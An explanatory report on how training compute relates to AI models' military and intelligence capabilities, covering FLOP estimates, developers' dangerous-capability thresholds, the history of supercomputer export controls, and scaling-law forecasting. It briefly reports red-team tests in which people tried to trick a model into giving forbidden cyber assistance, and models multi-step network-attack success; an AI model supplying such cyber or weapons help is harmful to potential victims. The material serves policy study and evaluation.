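# How computing power relates to the military and intelligence capabilities of AI

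## What are compute thresholds and capability thresholds?

For security reasons, governments want to know which AI models could break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon, or work through intercepted communications in bulk. These abilities are hard to measure before a model exists. Computing power, or "compute", is much easier to measure. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips, and developers who used more compute have generally produced more capable models. Lawmakers have therefore used compute as a stand-in for ability.

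A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule, reporting duty or inspection applies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as completing a network attack unaided, at which a developer or government treats a model as a security concern.

### Counting operations

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A limit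 in FLOP applies to a training run, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a data centre, whatever its owner does with it.

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model uses its parameters to predict each next token from the ones before it. For every token that passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That gives the standard approximation for inference compute, the compute that a finished model uses when it runs:

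inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Training costs more per token. After each prediction the training software works backwards through the model to find how every parameter should change to make the prediction better, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

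The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those add to the computation. Both formulas also leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long inputs.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. At the A100's rated speed, this is about 48,000 chip-weeks, so 10,000 chips would need about five weeks, or twelve at 40 per cent of that speed. The total is just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and training on another two trillion tokens would exceed it.

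Running the same model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A long task that consumes a million tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the developer could run 45 million such tasks before using as much compute as training did. For widely deployed systems, cumulative inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. So whoever obtains a finished model needs very little compute to use it once, but a great deal of hardware to use it on the scale of a large organisation.

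### What counts as training

Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge and skills by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of varied text. Post-training includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In cybersecurity, the score might depend on whether an attack program runs.

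Reinforcement learning uses both formulas, since the model has to generate its attempts (2 FLOP per parameter per token) before it can learn from them (another 6). Training the example model on a trillion tokens of its own attempts would take around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, adding 9 per cent to the compute used in pre-training.

Whether a threshold should also count compute used after pre-training is unsettled. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. They argued that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance rest on pre-training, and that re-measuring a model each time a downstream company fine-tunes it would be impractical. They also thought little compute would be left out, because fine-tuning usually came to about 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and to 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. The argument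 about size has probably held up least well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing the model Astra for release, describes a "large frontier RL [reinforcement learning] run" that the company had held back on safety grounds and restarted on 28 August, but does not give the run's size in FLOP.

The AI Act uses a broader count that includes the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. This seems right for security purposes. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a count limited to pre-training leaves out the compute behind that improvement.

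### How developers define dangerous capability

Capability thresholds come mainly from AI developers' safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines them in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk to society without mitigation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, given tools, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's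 maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the gravest class of agents recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat by itself. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need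 them during development.

OpenAI may change this wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, however, OpenAI applied the existing Critical definition for cybersecurity when it classified Astra as its first model at that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also sets separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to deploy them. It crosses the second if a well-resourced team (millions of dollars, recent PhDs from leading programmes) could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one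 of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The second threshold covers weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The two companies' definitions for novices are worded similarly, but a model could plausibly reach OpenAI's High level and stay below Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's definition covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon, deploying it, and catastrophic potential. OpenAI also measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever runs the tests. None of these definitions mentions an amount of compute.

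### Before and after the model exists

A developer can use the multiplication above to check a model against a compute threshold months before training produces its first results, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and book the chips in advance. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning proprietary details.

A capability threshold can only be applied once there is a model to test, so a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only after it exists and has to be guarded. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter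 security controls. Confirmation took until September, after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

Developers can test a model before it is finished. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes checks on successive versions of a model during development, and "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Testing earlier shortens the delay, but it still requires a partly trained model.

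Anthropic tried to anticipate when its models would reach a capability threshold. An early version of its policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that evaluators would have warning before a model crossed a threshold. In October 2024, the company conceded that its techniques could not predict that margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates (Anthropic, 2026). It can be hard to tell whether even a finished model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

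### The chain from compute to effect

A compute threshold can be checked early and with little effort, but it relies on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: more training compute produces more general ability, greater general ability brings the specific dangerous skill with it, and that skill changes what happens in the world.

The link between compute and general ability rests on scaling laws, which are statistical regularities that relate compute to a model's prediction error. Error falls smoothly as compute rises, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that success at real tasks follows less predictably. Developers can also waste compute. Using the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with a trillion active parameters on only 1.5 trillion tokens would normally produce a weaker model than the example above, and one that needs ten times as much compute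 per token to run. Developers can also gain ability with less compute, through better methods or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may be more accurate to think of compute as setting a ceiling on ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the upper range of benchmark scores that models reach at a given pre-training budget and examines how stable that boundary is over time.

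A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to any one skill. A strong general model may have seen little laboratory biology, while a small specialised model may be dangerous in one field and useless elsewhere. A November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, illustrates the difficulty. He suggested that developers set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

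That would measure general ability directly instead of inferring it from compute. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not translate directly into performance on tasks, and that letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI therefore wants to use the measure alongside other evaluations.

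Whether a dangerous capability found in testing leads to harm depends on conditions outside the test. If a model can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen, the outcome still depends on materials and equipment, on what the novice could have done without the model, and on whether the developer's safeguards hold. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals limit who can use a skill but do not remove it, and an intelligence service with its own unrestricted copy would not face them at all. Heim and Koessler add that how much a given model matters also depends on the number and determination of hostile actors and on society's capacity to absorb an attack.

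Compute is therefore, in their words, "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a cruder one for large-scale harm, which lies further down the chain. A capability threshold skips the two earlier steps and leaves only the step from capability to harm. So they would use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine closely, and capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum takes much the same position. It also describes a risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators can set such limits, in catastrophic failures per flight hour, because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and their risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to base a rule on.

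## How did governments link computing power to military uses before modern AI?

Before modern AI, governments tried to use computing power as a stand-in for military capability when they controlled supercomputer exports. The United States began restricting computer exports soon after the Second World War. From 1949 it coordinated with its allies through CoCom, a committee for keeping militarily useful Western technology out of the Eastern Bloc. Officials worried mostly about nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. Exporting a machine above a certain speed required a licence, and the buyer might have to accept safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance or audits of what ran on it.

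These limits were on speed, so they resemble a limit on a chip or data centre more than one on a training run. But the officials who set them had the familiar problem of judging from a machine's speed what a foreign military could do with it.

### From named machines to MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts that the two governments started with a list of about ten machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the US Commerce Department, which issues export licences, proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with a threshold of 160 million FLOP/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1.

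CoCom adopted a new measure in 1990, composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP covered whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic. It also adjusted for word length, the number of bits a processor uses to hold a number:

processor rating = operations per second × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The formula counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. It then combined a machine's processors into one rating, roughly equal to its speed in millions of FLOP/s. Officials could calculate this rating from the hardware specifications alone, which CoCom's members wanted because a limit based on test programs would have depended on the software.

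CTP was simple, but it left out memory size, physical size, reliability and most of the effect of the links between processors. In one weather-forecasting test, a cluster of up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS, ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray rated at 500. Adding up the workstations' ratings would have put the cluster ahead, at 640. There was no approved way to calculate CTP for a network of computers.

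### The two-sided test

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the 1995 study to find out whether any threshold still made sense. Goodman and colleagues started from three premises. Some important security problems must be impossible to solve without high-performance computing, or solvable only in a badly degraded form. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to exploit such computing. And the machines must have features that let governments control them.

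The first and third premises give an upper and a lower bound for the threshold. The lower bound is the performance of the best machine that governments cannot control, or of the best machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A threshold below it would burden manufacturers without stopping anyone. The upper bound comes from the important applications that need more performance than that. A threshold above their requirements would leave machines that can run them uncontrolled. If no important application needs more than an uncontrollable machine provides, the controls no longer protect anything.

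How easily a machine could be controlled depended on its size, the number sold, whether resellers handled it, the price of the cheapest version, and whether the owner could upgrade it alone. Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 that could be expanded to 18 processors, at a list price of $1.2 million for the full configuration. A buyer could start below the limit and add processor boards later without the company knowing. A supercomputer that cost over $10 million, sold in the tens, and was installed by the maker's staff was much easier to track. The study assumed that workstation-type machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, which put the lower bound of controllability at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, rising to 7,600 by 1997.

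The upper bound was harder to find. The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, but in three months they could interview only a small fraction of the teams. They asked each team for the least powerful computer that would do the job and looked up its rating. Engineers usually want a faster computer and were not used to the question, so their answers were partly guesswork. Some of the study's figures below are minimum requirements, and others are ratings of the machines teams used.

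| Application | MTOPS | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation nuclear weapon design | Below 1,500 | Sufficient; a personal computer would do |
| Later-generation nuclear weapon design | At least 1,500 | Necessary, along with data from nuclear tests |
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 0.8 | Estimated minimum; the designers used 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Machine used; 189 would probably have worked |
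| Candidate design for a later strike aircraft | 3,485 | Believed minimum; the team had moved to 4,864 |
| Modelling sound in shallow water, for submarine detection | 8,000–9,600 | Minimum |
| Development of acoustic sensors | 20,000 | Minimum, with large fast memory |
| Global weather forecast, 120 km resolution | About 200 | Sufficient |
| Tactical weather forecast, 45 km resolution | Over 10,000 | Necessary |

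The researchers found the traditional reasons for the controls weak. The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators, and for later designs test data mattered more than computing power. Brute-force codebreaking means trying every possible key, and separate computers can each search a share of the keys. The researchers concluded that cryptology could no longer justify a threshold (a later section covers present-day codebreaking). Stealth aircraft needed less computing power than people assumed, and other obstacles, such as composite materials, were harder to overcome.

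The demanding applications were those with a deadline or with calculations that were hard to divide among machines. Weather forecasts, for example, had to be finished before the weather arrived. Submarine designers ran acoustic simulations that took 10 to 20 hours each on a 21,125-MTOPS Cray and had to repeat them at least 2,000 times, or about two to five years of machine time. Across weapons research and development, though, more than two-thirds of the applications with usable data could run on computers whose export could not be effectively controlled.

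A workable threshold existed in 1995. One group of important applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, both above the lower bound of 4,200. But the lower bound was expected to exceed the first group's starting point by 1997.

Application requirements could also fall. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a problem of a given size, and the requirement never goes back up. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the US military's communications network, which ran mostly on Sun workstations, went from inadequate in late 1990 to efficient by February through software improvements alone. Hardware progress therefore raised the lower bound, while software progress reduced the number of applications above it. The study recommended recalculating both at least once a year.

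The sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found export controls still viable but much weaker. Many applications were of security interest, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that a lack of controllable hardware would severely delay.

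### Thresholds that followed the market

The US limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1993 to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the government set two limits for countries such as Russia and China, 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. It replaced these with a single limit of 28,000 in August 2000, then raised that to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, nearly a thousand times the 1993 level. One Nvidia A100, the chip from the previous section, can do 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about a hundred times the 2002 limit.

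The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the reasoning behind these changes for years. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1995 study had no empirical evidence for calling machines uncontrollable. The study's estimates of how many installed units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it never calculated what better control would cost. It also described only American uses of the computers, because the government had too little data on what other countries could do with them. Officials could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

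Most of this seems fair, and Goodman and colleagues had conceded that controllability was partly subjective. But GAO's evidence on the other side was not very strong. It found that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, but Goodman and colleagues had worried mainly about American machines escaping controls through resellers and upgrades. Agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded exported machines, but they were not well placed to find any. Inspections verified where a computer was but not how it was used, and China had not allowed them. Seventeen computers had also reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

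By 2000, the main problem for export controls was clustering, or linking computers so they work as one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated, partly because it did not account for memory access times or the connections between machines. Officials had set the new 28,000 limit slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer they expected to be widely available in early 2001. The law required the President to address every potential military use at the new level, but his report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that the 1998 study had listed as running on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS.

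The justifications for the next two increases had similar gaps. According to The Register (2001), the Clinton administration argued in part that buyers could always get such machines from other countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the January 2001 increase inadequately justified. For the 2002 increase, the government said ten companies would soon sell 32-processor servers near 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found only one that made them (*Export Controls*, 2002). Defense officials told GAO that the market and what the administration believed it could control, rather than military applications, had determined the level. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

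By then officials were using only the lower half of the two-sided test. They identified the level of computing power they could no longer control and raised the limit above it, without checking which military applications they would no longer be restricting.

GAO's position on clusters shifted somewhat. In 2000 it said they made the export controls ineffective. In 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy computing power they had struggled to assemble themselves, and cited a Defense Department analysis which found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. These claims can both be true, since clusters handled easily divided problems well and others badly. The controls could not account for that difference because they rated each machine by a single number.

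### Newer measures, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of FLOP/s. APP is a computer's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers. Under the initial limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and a machine made of ordinary processors above 2.5 trillion. The new measure was therefore less strict for commodity hardware, which was harder to control. It still ignored memory and the speed of the links between processors. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report justifying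 the new threshold again did not fully meet the legal requirements.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) suited simulations of explosions or airflow, which often need 64-bit precision. Neural networks can train at much lower precision. An A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, sixteen times its best 64-bit rate, but APP excludes the 16-bit rate.

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule on chip exports to China corrected this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. The department later called this score total processing performance (TPP). The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. It does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so a maker can't lower the score by quoting that precision instead. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes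 per second or more. It separately restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit FLOP/s (or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet. Because this definition counted all the computing power in a given space, it dealt with the clustering problem more directly than MTOPS had.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the main control. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 fell under the main control if its density reached 5.92, which made it harder to get around the rule by combining many small, efficient chips.

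TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the rule's lower limits, but it read its memory faster than Nvidia's flagship H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates text. TPP is also a peak rate for one chip, so it does not measure how many chips a buyer has, how efficiently they work together, or what the buyer trains on them.

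The Commerce Department gave military reasons for both rules. In 2022 it said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also cited human rights abuses. The 2023 rule put more emphasis on AI and added electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming to the military uses of concern.

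Neither rule's limit was based on how much computing power those uses need. The 4,800 limit is just below the score of the A100, a leading AI chip at the time. Goodman and colleagues had described this approach in 1995 as controlling whatever can be controlled, regardless of what particular applications need. It may be sensible when no one can say what the applications need, but the limit then reflects the performance of the best chips rather than the computing power at which a military capability begins.

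### What carries over to AI

The question of controllability still applies fairly well, at least to large training runs. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is big, expensive and dependent on specialist suppliers, like the supercomputers that officials could track in 1995, but a single chip is small and can change hands through resellers. In the 1990s, buyers could use clusters to get around the controls, but clusters did poorly on many problems. AI training divides well among thousands of chips with fast links, so the cluster is now the normal form of supercomputer. A limit on each chip makes a large cluster more expensive but does not cap its size.

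Hardware controls are also less effective after an AI model has been trained. A submarine designer in 1995 needed the fast computer for each of those 2,000 runs, and a second country that wanted the same results needed a comparable machine. But anyone who copies an AI model's parameters, or weights, does not have to train it, so a US rule of January 2025 tried to control exports of weights as well as chips.

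AI applications probably do not have fixed computing requirements of this kind. A 45 km weather forecast was a defined calculation with a deadline, so a meteorologist could identify a computer that was too slow. No one can calculate how much training a model needs before it can break into a hardened network. Researchers can record the least compute used to achieve this so far, but the next training method may need less. Requirements also fell in the 1990s, but the 1995 study could treat them as changing more slowly than hardware. A general model may also gain several dangerous skills in the same training run, which may leave no gap between groups of applications where a threshold could be set.

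Some intelligence work is closer to the old pattern. An agency that wants a model to read every message it intercepts can work out how much hardware it needs by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens it must process each day. That hardware is for inference, so a threshold on training compute would not capture this requirement.

A country's ability to use computing power still matters, and GAO repeatedly complained that officials had not examined it. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, found that the value of a fast computer to a nuclear programme depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on test data. After their nuclear tests in May 1998, India and Pakistan could make better use of the same machines, those between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. For AI, the equivalent of test data might be laboratory experience, access to a target network or a store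 of intercepted messages. Two states with the same chips and the same model could therefore gain very different capabilities, and a FLOP count would not show the difference.

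## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts average ability quite well when one developer scales up one training method. It is much less reliable for predicting any single skill or for comparing models from different developers and years. The prediction goes from compute to the model's error on text, then to test scores, and then to the skill a government is worried about, and each step adds its own errors.

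### From compute to loss

Loss is the same quantity as the log-perplexity in Pachocki's proposal, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from the most widely used scaling law, which in the usual notation is:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. Researchers train a series of small models and choose E, A, B, α and β to fit the results.

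Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. With the best split, the avoidable part of the loss follows a power law in compute, C:

loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ / (α + β))

If α and β are both 0.3, which is close to published estimates, the exponent is −0.15. Increasing compute tenfold then reduces the avoidable loss by about 29 per cent, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute.

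A team at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that, as training compute grows, developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. A team at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that developers under-trained early language models because of the OpenAI result.

Lourie and colleagues think bad forecasts come mainly from poor tuning of the small models. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The researchers fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but the forecasts were weak, and the forecasts became accurate only with 256. Small models are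 especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The researchers warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when a forecast reaches far beyond the data.

A careful developer can forecast its model's loss fairly well, but an outsider who knows only the FLOP count can at most estimate the loss of a well-executed training run using that much compute.

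### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and scores on them are less regularly related to loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse with scale or suddenly jumped. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's models improved and then declined, while another group's followed a clean scaling law.

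The results of Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more encouraging. Working at Apple, they skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute, because errors compound when a forecast goes through two stages. Their formula, after a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, is:

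−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 benchmarks, using training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports an average error of 2.0 points, across 66 tasks, for a neural network that extrapolates from a model's earlier scores, compared with 3.6 points for standard S-shaped curves.

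These findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for this test and did not extrapolate very far. OpenAI extrapolated much further when it forecast GPT-4's average result on a coding benchmark from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute, although performance on some individual problems got worse with scale.

Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. This is a serious limitation for security purposes, because a new dangerous capability may well start out as a task that none of the small models can do at all, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

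Training compute is a rougher guide when comparing models from different developers. Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that collects data on AI models and their compute. Its *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that, above 10^24 FLOP, models trained with ten times more compute score about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On hard mathematics problems the gain is about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the trend. Newer models also outperform older ones trained with the same compute.

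Zhang and colleagues' upper boundary, mentioned in the first section, avoids some of this scatter. They set it at the score that 98 per cent of models fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics and 42 per cent on GPQA. They then checked whether a boundary fitted to models from one period held for models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

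Using compute to forecast the performance of the next period's models reduced the error by only about a fifth on the researchers' main measure, compared with a flat line that ignored compute. The steps after pre-training also mattered more for some skills than for others. Models that had only been pre-trained were already near the boundary on knowledge tests but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following.

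### From benchmark scores to a particular skill

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index came out. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

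The median correlation between a single benchmark and the index is 0.90, but Epoch AI found a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Squaring a correlation gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the index accounts for, which is 81 per cent at the median and only 21 per cent at the lowest. Both percentages are probably too high, because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

Among the strongest models, the index often does not show which is better at a given task. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering benchmarks, with 167 to Astra's 164. Specialised models can also score low on the index, so a biology model with a low score could still be dangerous.

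Good benchmark scores don't guarantee good work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test in November 2026 in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. The next section covers tests of complete cyber-attacks, which are more direct evidence about one dangerous skill.

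### Smooth averages and abrupt gains

Success at a long task can rise much faster than the skills it requires. Suppose a network attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of success at one step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 20 steps |
|---|---|
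| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from 90 to 95 per cent success per step scores only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it completes the attack three times as often. Forecast errors grow in the same way. The average error in the Apple study was two percentage points. If a developer expects 93 per cent per step and is off by that much in either direction, the chance of completing the attack could be from 15 to 36 per cent.

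In a real attack, a model that notices a failed step may be able to try again. If the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, one retry per step raises the chance of completing each step from 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of completing all 20 to 82 per cent. In a well-guarded network, though, the first failure might set off an alarm. A model that lacks one of the necessary skills will also fail, however good it is at the other 19 steps.

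Averaging over many tasks can also hide sudden jumps on individual ones. If 100 problems each go from unsolvable to easy, but at different amounts of compute, the average score rises smoothly. Loss can hide jumps too, because it is an average over every token in the test text. If one token in 10,000 belongs to working attack code, halving the loss on those tokens lowers the average by about 0.005 per cent, too little to notice.

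Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps are real. Some are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when evaluators give partial credit. Others seem to be real and occur once the loss falls below a certain level. Lourie and colleagues (2025) note that a better metric removes some jumps but not others. Knowing that a jump is an artefact of scoring is only partly reassuring for a defender, who cares whether the whole attack works, though evaluators might get some warning by scoring the individual steps.

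### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that Epoch does not use compute or release dates to calculate ECI scores. Any relationship between compute and the scores is therefore a finding about the models rather than something built into the method.

Within one family of models, training compute and capability are strongly related. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same two trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion parameters took ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion. In Epoch AI's scores published in September 2026, the smaller model has 98.4 and the larger one 113.6, a gain of about 15 points.

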